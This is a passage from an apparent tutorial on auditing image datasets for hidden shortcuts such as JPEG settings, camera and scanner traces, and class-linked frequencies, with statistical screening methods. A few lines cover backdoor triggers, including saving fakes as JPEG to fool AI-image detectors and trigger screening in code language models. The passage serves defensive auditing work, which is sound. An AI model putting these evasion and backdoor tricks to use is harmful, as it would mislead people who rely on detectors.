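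Cropping out marks at the edge of an image doesn't always solve the problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers cropped X-rays to the lungs, removed artefacts from low-resolution PDF files and eliminated differences in patients' ages, but their networks could still use signals specific to the data source to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia. The researchers suggest that sicker patients may lie down for the scan while others stand, or that a COVID-19 ward may have its own X-ray machine with a signature that a network can learn. Such a signature could be spread faintly over the whole picture, where neither a heat map nor a text detector would reveal it. Grouping the files by hospital and machine would still reveal the correlation if those details had been recorded.

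## Finding traces of compression, resizing and cameras

Cameras, scanners and image software leave faint patterns across a whole picture. Acquisition traces come from the lens, sensor, scanner or camera software, and processing traces come from later handling, such as compression, resizing or sharpening. People rarely notice these traces because they don't change what the picture shows. But if a trace correlates with a label, a classifier can learn to predict the label from it, just as it can from a logo.

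### How JPEG changes the pixels

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by storing fine detail less precisely than coarse detail. The encoder first separates brightness from colour. It often halves the width and height of the two colour channels, a setting known as 4:2:0 (4:4:4 keeps them at full size). It then splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value, so mid-grey becomes zero.

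Next, the discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The amount of pattern (u, v) in a block is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here f(x, y) is the value of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other inputs. The transform turns the block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients without losing information. The encoder then divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number, which does lose information. To display the picture, a decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same entries and reverses the transform.

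Suppose a block contains a vertical edge, so that every row has four pixels of brightness 100 followed by four of 160. Only five of its coefficients differ from zero. With the tables that the common libjpeg software uses at quality 75 and quality 95, they come out as follows:

| Pattern | Coefficient | Table entry, quality 75 | Restored value | Table entry, quality 95 | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
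| (0, 0) | 16 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| (1, 0) | −217.5 | 6 | −216 | 1 | −217 |
| (3, 0) | 76.4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 76 |
| (5, 0) | −51.0 | 20 | −60 | 4 | −52 |
| (7, 0) | 43.3 | 31 | 31 | 6 | 42 |

For pattern (3, 0) at quality 75, for example, 76.4 / 8 is 9.55, which rounds to 10, and decoding multiplies 10 by 8 to get 80. The four pixels of 100 decode to about 99, 103, 97 and 100, which creates a faint ripple beside the edge. At quality 95, all four decode to 100.

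A single plain block may therefore show no trace of a high quality setting, but a photograph has thousands of blocks. At quality 75 their coefficients for pattern (3, 0) cluster around multiples of 8, and at quality 95 around multiples of 2, so the two settings leave different statistics whatever the picture shows. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers typically blurs the clusters by about 0.3. The encoder also treats each block separately, which can leave small jumps in brightness every eight pixels. Attackers can plant a backdoor that responds to compression or optimise a trigger over the frequency patterns.

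A JPEG file stores its quantisation tables in a header, so an auditor can read them without decoding the image. Converting the file to PNG, which stores pixels exactly, removes the tables but leaves the compression traces in the pixels.

### Resizing, lenses and sensors

Resizing software calculates new pixels from old ones. Doubling a row of 10, 20 and 40 by linear interpolation gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, where every second pixel is exactly the average of its neighbours. Real scenes don't have this regularity. Shrinking a picture averages pixels together, which lowers the noise. Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, so a pixel of 120 in an area that averages 110 might become 130.

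Lenses leave traces because glass bends blue light more than red light. The red, green and blue images on the sensor therefore differ slightly in size, and edges have thin coloured fringes that grow towards the corners of the picture. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict how two patches of a photograph lie relative to each other, hoping it would learn about objects. But the network could use the fringes to work out where in the photograph a patch came from, and so solve part of the task without recognising anything. The researchers altered the colours of the training patches to suppress this cue. The training used no class labels, so the shortcut was unrelated to them.

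A camera's sensor adds noise, which grows when the camera amplifies a weak signal in poor light. The sensor's pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity, so one camera leaves much the same pattern in all its pictures. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera's software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This leaves regularities much like those from resizing. The software then usually reduces noise and sharpens the picture, and each manufacturer does this differently.

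### How a trace becomes tied to a label

Suppose the agency exports its kettle pictures at quality 95, while the marketplace's app compresses sellers' photos to quality 75. If an auditor crops out the agency's logo, the compression quality still links the kettle pictures to their source.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the association between JPEG settings and class labels in ImageNet using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). V was 0.047 for the usual thousand-class ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, but averaging over so many classes can hide a strong link in one of them. For example, a dataset could have a thousand equally large classes, with images split evenly between quality 75 and quality 95 in every class except kettles, where all have quality 95. V would be only about 0.03, even though quality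 75 would rule out a kettle.

Camera settings correlate with subjects too. About 40 million pictures in a cleaned version of LAION carry Exif tags, in which cameras record their settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these pictures into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

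To test whether such links affect a model, the team recompressed ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings and gave each picture its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. As p rose, the JPEG setting became easier to read from the trained ResNet-50's internal features and interfered more with its classification. With strong links, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures that had the same link. The model trained with p = 0 retained less information about JPEG settings than one trained on the original files, which the researchers take as a sign that the original links matter. However, random recompression also makes the training pictures more varied, which could by itself make the model less sensitive to JPEG settings.

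A whole dataset can have a recognisable signature. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name which of 12 datasets a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, according to *Name that manufacturer* (2020), a study of scanner bias in head CT. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He used modern networks and got above 62% in all 20 combinations of datasets they tried and above 80% in 16 of them. Even very small models did well. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists ways the test has since been used on driving scenes, licence plates and brain scans.

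Datasets also differ in what they depict, so these accuracies don't show how much invisible traces contribute. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) began to separate the causes by training a network to tell which of three web collections a picture came from. The network was right 82.0% of the time on unaltered pictures. The paper then retrained it on altered copies, such as depth maps, which keep the layout of a scene but discard its texture, so any accuracy that remains on them can't come from compression noise.

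### Real photographs and generated ones

Detectors of AI-generated pictures are the clearest case of a processing trace becoming a shortcut. Developers train them on photographs labelled "real" and generated pictures labelled "fake", and the two sets usually come from different sources. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues compared six datasets for this task in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024). In all six, most or all of the photographs had been JPEG-compressed, while the generated pictures were PNG files. In GenImage, one of the largest, the photographs come from ImageNet, mostly at JPEG quality 96, and the fakes come from eight generators.

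The researchers trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test pictures. Accuracy dropped sharply even at quality 95, because the detectors classified many fakes as real. Compression could have caused this just by destroying the generators' own traces, so the researchers repeated the test on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. Compression still made a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney more likely to classify a picture as real. It classified 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 94.84% after compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60.

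JPEG compression is therefore a natural trigger for these detectors, and people can rarely see it. An attacker can activate it just by saving a fake as a JPEG. The detector trained on pictures from BigGAN, an older generator, classified all pictures at JPEG quality 95 as real. For fakes, part of the effect may still come from compression removing the generator's traces.

Image size was a second shortcut. Each generator produces pictures of one fixed size, such as 512 × 512 pixels, while photographs vary in size. Since the detectors resize every image to 224 × 224, the amount of resizing can reveal the original size. Detectors did worse on photographs that were close in size to the fakes in their training data.

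Grommelt and colleagues then matched the compression of the two classes by keeping only photographs at quality 96 and compressing the fakes to the same quality. On pictures at quality 95 from all generators, the retrained detectors averaged 67.17% accuracy, compared with 53.91% before. For generators with 512-pixel output, they also restricted the photographs to sides of 450 to 550 pixels. With both format and size equalised, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a transformer model, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. They also balanced the ImageNet classes between real and fake, so format and size may not explain the whole gain. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, another generator with 512-pixel output, probably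 because the original score had benefited from the shared size.

The problem is older than modern generators. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trace it to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that edited and untouched pictures in a dataset for detecting edited photographs had different JPEG qualities. Their own training set contains 51,517 photographs and 309,102 altered versions of them made with Stable Diffusion, so the real and fake pictures share their content. The detector works on large crops to avoid resizing.

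Guillaro and colleagues present this approach as a way to avoid differences in format, but Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) object in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that it still overlooks them. Chen and colleagues studied photographs that had been through the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses and rebuilds pictures. The copies looked identical to the originals but contained more fine detail, possibly because JPEG compression had removed it from the originals. One detector flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers deleted a small part of the highest frequencies.

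To close the gap, they copied the fine detail of each photograph into its rebuilt version and blended the two. A detector trained on these pairs averaged 95.5% on GenImage when all the fakes were compressed to quality 96, compared with 86.2% for the same design trained on plain rebuilt copies. Compressing GenImage's fakes to quality 96 before a test is now standard practice, according to *Where Detectors Fail* (2026). *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that rebuilt training pictures from a single source cover only some of the artefacts that other generators leave. The real photographs are a weak point too. *Deepfakes* (2025) found that benchmarks keep reusing the same few collections of old, mostly low-resolution JPEGs, taken before phones routinely enhanced their pictures with modern software.

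A drop in accuracy after compression doesn't prove that a detector uses compression as a shortcut. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, separate the two by measuring the score shift

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

where C(x) is the detector's probability that picture x is generated and T is a change such as compression. If compression merely destroys evidence, the scores of real and fake pictures both drift towards 0.5, so their shifts have opposite signs and roughly cancel. If compression counts as evidence for one class, both groups move in the same direction.

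Ricker and colleagues trained three small detectors that differed in how their training pictures were compressed. The first was trained with random compression on both classes, and its scores shifted on average by +0.077 for real pictures and −0.030 for fakes. The second was trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, and its scores moved strongly towards "real" for both groups, by −0.489 and −0.571. The third was trained on uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes, and its scores moved the other way, by +0.624 and +0.252. Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors with compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to grey. Each of the six showed bias under at least one of these changes. The detector by Guillaro and colleagues was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression on one pair of datasets but less so on the other. A detector named AIDE became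 more accurate on average under compression on one pair of datasets while its scores moved towards "real", so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the bias.

### What visual encoders retain

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a visual encoder, a large pretrained model that turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding), instead of training from scratch. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 visual encoders without further training. Twenty-four were vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, eleven were trained on ImageNet labels, and twelve were self-supervised models such as DINOv2, which learn from pictures alone, typically by matching altered copies of the same picture.

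To study processing traces, the researchers could apply the changes themselves. They processed each training picture in ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, with a randomly chosen setting. The options were six JPEG settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution), three strengths of sharpening, three sizes and four interpolation methods. They trained a linear probe, a small linear model, to predict the setting from the embeddings.

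With some vision-language models, the probe identified the JPEG setting, sharpening and resizing more than 80% of the time on ImageNet. Guessing would give 17% for JPEG and 33% for the other two. ConvNeXt models trained on labels also did well, while self-supervised models generally retained the least of this information. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, though the best models were still well above the 25% expected by chance.

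Testing for camera traces required new data, so the team collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with Exif tags, taking at most ten per photographer per month. No photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. Some subjects, such as birds, may be more common in pictures from one brand of camera, which would let the probe guess the brand from the subject. The team therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving almost nothing to recognise. From the remaining border, the probe identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every vision-language model, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance among nine manufacturers. Accuracy was higher without the cover, which suggests that cameras and subjects are correlated.

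To learn whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. For ImageNet they used the ten nearest. They compared five arrangements:

| Training pictures of the correct class | Training pictures of other classes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Same setting as the test picture | Same setting as the test picture | Baseline |
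| Another setting | Another setting | Ordinary robustness test |
| Same setting as the test picture | Another setting | Trace agrees with the label |
| Another setting | Same setting as the test picture | Trace conflicts with the label |
| Random settings | Random settings | More realistic mix |

Accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline when all training pictures had a different setting or random settings. It changed considerably for some models when the trace agreed or conflicted with the label. A standard robustness test changes every picture in the same way, so it would miss most of this effect. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and the effect of interpolation was mostly insignificant. Vision-language models were the most sensitive and self-supervised models the least.

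The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a phone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, each encoder had to rank its partner above all the other pictures in the collection. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query, and at least one fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85%.

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements are extreme, and they change the reference pictures as well as the test picture. The results show that a trace can affect a prediction, but they don't include an attack success rate. If a classifier's training data have no link between settings and labels, the classifier might ignore information that a probe can easily read from the embedding.

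The later measurements by Stojnić and colleagues show that a network can carry a readable trace of JPEG compression that has little effect on its predictions. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a probe identified the JPEG setting 37.3% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. But object recognition differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the agreeing and conflicting arrangements. The JPEG setting was easy to read from the network's early and middle stages and harder to read from the deeper ones. In a network trained on data with a strong link between setting and label, it kept getting easier to read through to the last stage. An auditor who probes only the early stages could therefore find a trace that the final prediction hardly uses.

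Self-supervised training usually applies heavy blurring and colour changes to images, unlike most vision-language training. Ramos and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference between the two groups of models. When they trained a vision-language model with these changes, processing traces became much harder to read and interfered less with recognition, although the effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. This doesn't explain all the variation, because SigLIP retains less about JPEG settings than some other vision-language models that also train without these changes.

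### Scanners and hospitals

In pathology, a laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue and a scanner digitises it. Staining, scanning and patients all vary between hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large encoders trained on such pictures. A classifier could predict the medical centre from their embeddings more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on the encoders confused one cancer with another, the errors weren't random. The study attributes them to pictures of the wrongly predicted cancer from the same centre.

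The study also introduced a Robustness Index, which measures how far biology, rather than the medical centre, determines which pictures are nearest to each other in an encoder's embeddings. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the PathoROB benchmark, which uses the index on 28 biological classes from 34 centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since covered 20 encoders and revealed persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences.

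Scanning the same slides on several machines isolates the scanner's effect. Comparing hospitals doesn't, because their differences can also come from stains or surgical methods. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, tested encoders on a multi-scanner dataset and found that they still showed scanner bias. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites another study of identical slides, in which the scanner shifted the models' probabilities while the AUC stayed largely stable. For example, if a scanner adds 0.1 to every slide's cancer score, the slides keep their order and the AUC stays the same. But a slide that scored 0.45 now passes a threshold of 0.5, and a hospital that checks only the AUC would miss the change in diagnosis.

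### An audit for invisible traces

The auditor first tabulates each class's file formats, dimensions, quantisation tables, colour resolution and, where the tags survive, cameras and scanners. This takes little computing power and can expose a serious problem at once. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) sampled 250 real and 250 generated faces from one of its test collections. All the real files shared one quantisation table and all the generated files shared another, so a program could have separated the classes without reading any pixels. The paper reports an AUC of 0.9961 for one detector on this collection and states that the effect of compression on this score is unknown.

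A file name doesn't always show how a picture was previously saved. Ricker and colleagues excluded a set of generated pictures from their tests because its PNG files had previously been JPEGs. Some of the photographs that Grommelt and colleagues catalogued were also JPEGs saved as PNGs. The auditor has to check the pixels of such files for JPEG's clusters and eight-pixel grid.

The next step tests whether the pixels contain label information that doesn't depend on the object. The auditor subtracts a slightly blurred copy from each picture, which leaves mostly noise and fine texture, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from patches of what remains. Patches from the corners are best, because outlines of the object survive the subtraction and corners are less likely to contain them. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network that received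 only the top left 20 × 20 pixels of each picture in a face dataset classified the pictures far better than chance, without needing to recognise a face.

Corners can contain legitimate context, such as sky behind an aeroplane, so the auditor should also test the probe on pictures from suppliers absent from its training data. If the probe predicts "kettle" well for the old suppliers but no better than chance for new ones, it has probably learned to recognise the suppliers.

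The auditor then resizes and re-encodes every picture in the same way and repeats the measurements. Results that disappear probably depended on format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) used this check to examine why heavy compression seemed to improve one detector. Re-encoding all pictures at quality 95 reduced the improvement from 0.022 to 0.011 in AUC, and almost all of the remainder came from BigGAN's pictures. The ranking of the detectors stayed the same, so file format didn't explain it. If re-encoding isn't practical, the auditor can report results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, as *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does.

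Pictures re-encoded with the same settings can still differ in their compression traces, because a second JPEG compression leaves different traces from a first. In the dataset of *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the real pictures were in WebP, another compressed format, and the fakes were JPEGs. The paper warns that saving everything as JPEG could introduce a new shortcut, since only the fakes would then have been JPEG-compressed twice, with both compression grids in the same position. Grommelt and colleagues largely avoided this problem by selecting photographs that already had JPEG quality 96 and compressing only the fakes. Training a probe on the re-encoded files can show whether any such difference remains.

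In the marketplace example, the probe might still find that kettle pictures have less noise than the rest, because the agency uses better cameras. The auditor would then need an insertion test, as with the logo, but this one would reduce the noise in toaster pictures to the same level.

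## Screening a whole dataset for patterns linked to labels

The searches described so far started from a guess about the mark, such as lettering or a JPEG setting, or from a trained model's heat maps or internal features. An auditor can also screen the dataset without a particular mark in mind. The auditor lists many properties a picture might have, counts how often each occurs in each class, and examines the pairs of property and class that occur far more often than expected. Since this doesn't require a trained model, the auditor can do it before anyone uses the data.

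### What to count

A candidate feature can be anything a program can check in the same way for every picture. Some features come from the file, such as its dimensions or quantisation tables, and others from detectors for lettering, borders or common objects. To catch a mark that no detector is built to find, the auditor can divide every picture into a grid and record which cells are unusually bright, flat or busy. The marketplace's logo would then show up as an unusually large number of kettle pictures with a bright lower right cell.

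Many of these properties are measurements, which the auditor can turn into yes-or-no features with a cut-off, e.g. whether an image's lower right cell is among the brightest 1% of all lower right cells. It is best to fix the cut-off before looking at the labels, because trying twenty cut-offs and keeping the one with the strongest link amounts to running twenty tests.

Everyday objects can be candidate triggers too. UChicago SAND Lab's *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, the project page for *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, describes a search using a graph in which each point is an object class and a line joins two classes that appear together in a picture. The lab uses measures of centrality, or how well connected a point is, to find objects that often appear beside many others. These objects suit an attacker who wants to relabel pictures and plant a trigger for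 any of several classes. Someone looking for natural triggers would instead want an object that appears mostly beside one class.

### Lift, log-odds and mutual information

Take a dataset about the size of ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 equal classes. A detector finds the same small mark on 2,600 pictures, and 260 of them show teapots. Each class has 1,300 pictures, so if the mark had nothing to do with the class, one would expect 2,600 × 1,300 / 1,300,000 = 2.6 marked teapots. The lift is the observed number divided by the expected one:

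lift = P(mark and class) / (P(mark) × P(class)) = 260 / 2.6 = 100

Even with a lift of 100, only 10% of the marked pictures show teapots, because teapots make up just 0.1% of the whole dataset. The auditor should therefore also check which classes the other 2,340 marked pictures belong to. If they are spread evenly, every other class has two or three. But if 1,000 of them show coffee mugs, the mark is much stronger evidence for mugs than for teapots, and adding it to a picture would be more likely to produce "coffee mug" than "teapot".

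The log-odds ratio compares how common the mark is inside and outside the class:

log-odds ratio = ln[(a / b) / (c / d)]

Here a and b are the numbers of teapot pictures with and without the mark (260 and 1,040), and c and d are the same counts for all other pictures (2,340 and 1,296,360). The ratio inside the brackets is about 139, and its logarithm is 4.9. The standard error is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), or 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 5.1. If one of the counts is zero, the formula is undefined, and the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to all four.

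Odds show how the mark could combine with the rest of a picture. The mark appears on 20% of teapot pictures and 0.18% of all others, so seeing it multiplies the odds of "teapot" by 111. If the visible object leaves the odds at 1 to 50, the mark raises them to 111 to 50, a probability of 69%. If the object is plainly a sports car and the odds are 1 to 10,000, the probability rises to only about 1%. This calculation assumes that the mark is as common on clear teapot pictures as on unclear ones, and that the model weighs evidence in proportion to the counts. Training doesn't guarantee the second assumption, and the copyright tag on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures did override a visible sports car.

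Mutual information measures how much the mark reduces uncertainty about the class, averaged over all pictures:

I(M; Y) = Σ P(m, y) log₂[P(m, y) / (P(m) P(y))]

Summing over the four combinations of marked or unmarked and teapot or not gives 0.0011 bits. The total uncertainty about whether a random picture shows a teapot is 0.0114 bits, so knowing whether the picture has the mark removes roughly a tenth of it.

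These measures can rank the same features very differently. Suppose the screen also turns up a rare stamp on three pictures, all of teapots, and a white background on a fifth of the dataset that is three times as common among teapots:

| Feature | Pictures with it | Teapots with it | Expected | Lift | Log-odds ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mark | 2,600 | 260 | 2.6 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.0011 |
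| Rare stamp | 3 | 3 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 0.00002 |
| White background | 260,000 | 780 | 260 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.0006 |

Lift and log-odds rank the rare stamp first, although a model is unlikely to learn it from only three pictures. Mutual information ranks the stamp last but rates the white background fairly highly, even though 99.7% of pictures with that background don't show a teapot. It also doesn't distinguish positive from negative links, so a mark that is unusually rare on teapots can score well too. For finding triggers, a sensible compromise is to drop features that occur on fewer than, say, 20 pictures of the class, then rank the rest by lift or log-odds.

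A recorded attribute can predict the label without being visible in the picture. If sellers list most of their kettles in November, the upload date helps to predict "kettle", but a model that receives only pixels may have no way to read the date. *Data AUDIT* (2023) therefore separates an attribute's utility from its detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, written in the equivalent form

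MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H stands for uncertainty and the bar means "once one knows". Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the picture. With Â for that prediction, the formula is

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

Both terms include the label because the label alone can help predict the attribute. If most kettle pictures come from one agency, for example, a model could predict the agency just by recognising a kettle. Comparing pictures with the same label rules this out, so a high value means that the model can predict the attribute from something else in the picture.

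Attributes that score high on both utility and detectability are the most likely shortcuts, but they may also be legitimate. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which uses the same two measures, points out that a causally relevant feature also scores high on both, so someone who knows the field still has to review the list.

### How many links arise by chance

Suppose the auditor screens 500 candidate features against 1,000 classes, which makes 500,000 tests. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the feature and the class were unrelated. If a mark appears on 2,600 pictures and one class contains 10 of them instead of the expected 2.6, the p-value is about 0.0004. Even if no feature has a real link to any class, about 0.001 × 500,000 = 500 pairs will fall below a threshold of 0.001. The number may be lower for rare marks,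 because counts are whole numbers and the possible p-values can skip from above the threshold to well below it. Each of these pairs could look convincing by itself, since 10 pictures instead of 2.6 is a lift of nearly 4.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk of any false alarm in the whole screen, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 500,000 = 0.0000001. The mark on 2,600 pictures now needs only 16 pictures in one class, up from 10, and the 260 teapots still pass easily. The correction works even if the tests depend on each other. They do here, because a marked picture that goes to one class can't go to another.

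A false-discovery correction allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the results. The usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value and q is the acceptable share of false alarms. The auditor then keeps the first k results. For example, if q is 5% and 200 pairs have p-values below 0.00002, all 200 pass, since 200 / 500,000 × 0.05 = 0.00002. About ten pairs would fall below that threshold by chance, which is 5% of 200. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of dependent ones. A stricter version covers any dependence by dividing the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 13.7 for half a million tests.

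False-discovery control suits a first screen because the auditor will test the links that pass on a model anyway, so a few false positives add only a few unnecessary tests. Bonferroni correction makes more sense if the auditor wants to accuse a supplier based on a single link.

Neither correction shows whether a link is large enough to matter. If a class had 340 pictures with a white background instead of the expected 260, the link would pass the stricter Bonferroni threshold even though its lift is only 1.3.

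A model can also learn a link that arose by chance, because the link is still present in the training pictures. But learning a mark that appears on seven extra teapots would improve the model's training performance very little, and chance practically never produces a link as large as 260 instead of 2.6 when the pictures are independent. The corrections mainly keep the auditor from investigating hundreds of weak candidates.

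Held-out confirmation is a simpler safeguard. The auditor searches one half of the pictures and tests only the surviving pairs on the other half. If 500 pairs survive the first search by chance, a second test at a significance level of 0.001 should pass only 0.5 of them on average. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the lift, since the highest values in any large search are partly due to luck. However, each half contains fewer marked pictures, so the auditor may miss rare marks.

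Label permutation replaces the formulas with a simulation. The auditor shuffles the labels among the pictures, which breaks any real link but leaves the class sizes and features unchanged, then reruns the whole screen and records the smallest of the 500,000 p-values. After 999 shuffles, the auditor compares these values with the smallest p-value under the real labels. If there were no link, the probability that the real one would be lower than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. Each value is already the smallest of 500,000, so no further correction is necessary. The method also works well with overlapping features, such as "has lettering" and "has lettering in the lower right", because shuffling the labels doesn't change how often they occur together.

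### Pictures from the same uploader

All of this treats each picture as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong. Suppose the 2,600 marked pictures came from ten uploaders with 260 pictures each, and each uploader photographed only one class, different from the others'. Teapots and nine other classes would each have a lift of 100. An ordinary shuffle scatters each uploader's pictures over the whole dataset, so it would practically never put 260 marked pictures in one class, and the link to teapots would look overwhelming. Yet the mark has no particular connection with teapots, because uploaders who specialise are enough to produce this pattern.

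The auditor should therefore keep each uploader's pictures together and shuffle which class each uploader gets. Every shuffle then produces a class with at least 260 marked pictures, so the real count is unremarkable. The sample is effectively ten uploaders rather than 2,600 pictures. If uploaders cover several classes, the auditor can swap whole lists of labels between uploaders with the same number of pictures, which also preserves the class sizes. When the auditor checks a pattern on held-out data, all of an uploader's pictures must go into the same half. Otherwise, a pattern caused by one uploader's habits can appear in both halves and seem confirmed. For web datasets that no longer record the uploader, the web domain may work as a substitute.

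Without this grouping, every habit of a prolific uploader, such as using the same camera or tablecloth, would appear in the results as a separate discovery. But a link that fails the grouped test can still cause harm, because a model trained on the 260 marked teapots may learn the mark. The test only shows whether teapot pictures from an eleventh uploader would be likely to have the mark too. It makes sense to keep very large links on the list for insertion tests even if they fail the grouped test, and to note how many uploaders they come from.

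Even a well-established link may be too weak to steer a model by itself. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, screened the training data of language models for code by computing, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the share of its occurrences that fell under a target label. They flagged tokens more than three standard deviations above the average share. The five highest-scoring tokens worked only slightly better as triggers than random ones. But triggers found by optimising against a model each contained at least one flagged token, and removing it weakened the trigger much more than removing other tokens did. The screen had apparently found only parts of triggers. If images behave similarly, an auditor should try combinations of marks as well as single ones.

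### Frequencies linked to a class

A screen can also look for patterns that have no fixed place in the picture. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves that cross the whole frame, where u and v are the number of times a wave repeats across and down. Low frequencies make up broad shapes and high frequencies fine texture. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, averaged the strength of each wave over all the pictures of a class:

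E꜀(u, v) = average of |Fₓ(u, v)| over the pictures x in class c

They then compared each class with all the others:

ADCS꜀(u, v) = Σⱼ sign(E꜀(u, v) − Eⱼ(u, v))

The sum covers every other class j, and the sign is +1 if class c has the stronger wave and −1 if it has the weaker one. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, scores can range from −9 to 9. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds had less energy than other classes across almost the whole spectrum.

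The score counts only the signs of differences, so a tiny difference affects it as much as a large one. If ten classes had identical spectra apart from random variation, some class would still score 9 at each frequency. A high score over a range of frequencies, as for zebras, is harder to explain by chance, and shuffling the labels would show how often chance produces one.

Networks seem to learn such differences early. The researchers made four artificial datasets, each with a class that contained frequencies from only one band. A ResNet18 learned this class first in all four, even when its band was the highest. On ImageNet-10, zebras and hummingbirds were also among the classes the network learned fastest.

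These spectra come from the data alone. To find which frequencies a trained network relied on, Wang and colleagues deleted one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. For each class, they then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and filtered the rest out of every test picture. The network still recognised container ships and Siamese cats after filtering for their own class. Applying the same filters to pictures of other classes shifted the predictions towards "container ship" and "Siamese cat". The researchers treat it as a sign of a frequency shortcut when the filtered pictures produce many correct and many false predictions of the same class.

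This result suggests a possible trigger but doesn't establish one. The filter removes 95% of the frequencies, so a person might not recognise the picture either, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if somebody added the remaining frequencies to an intact photograph. Class-linked frequencies also aren't always spurious, since a zebra's stripes produce strong high frequencies.

Testing frequencies one at a time, as the earlier method did, is slow. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, estimated that it would take 8,500 hours on one graphics processor for a ResNet18 on all thousand ImageNet classes, while their new search took 220 hours. The new search divides the spectrum into large blocks, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures how well the model recognises each class from what remains. The best selections go on to the next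 stage, which uses smaller blocks and again keeps 60%. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). Random selection also takes account of frequencies that matter only in combination, which the earlier method could miss.

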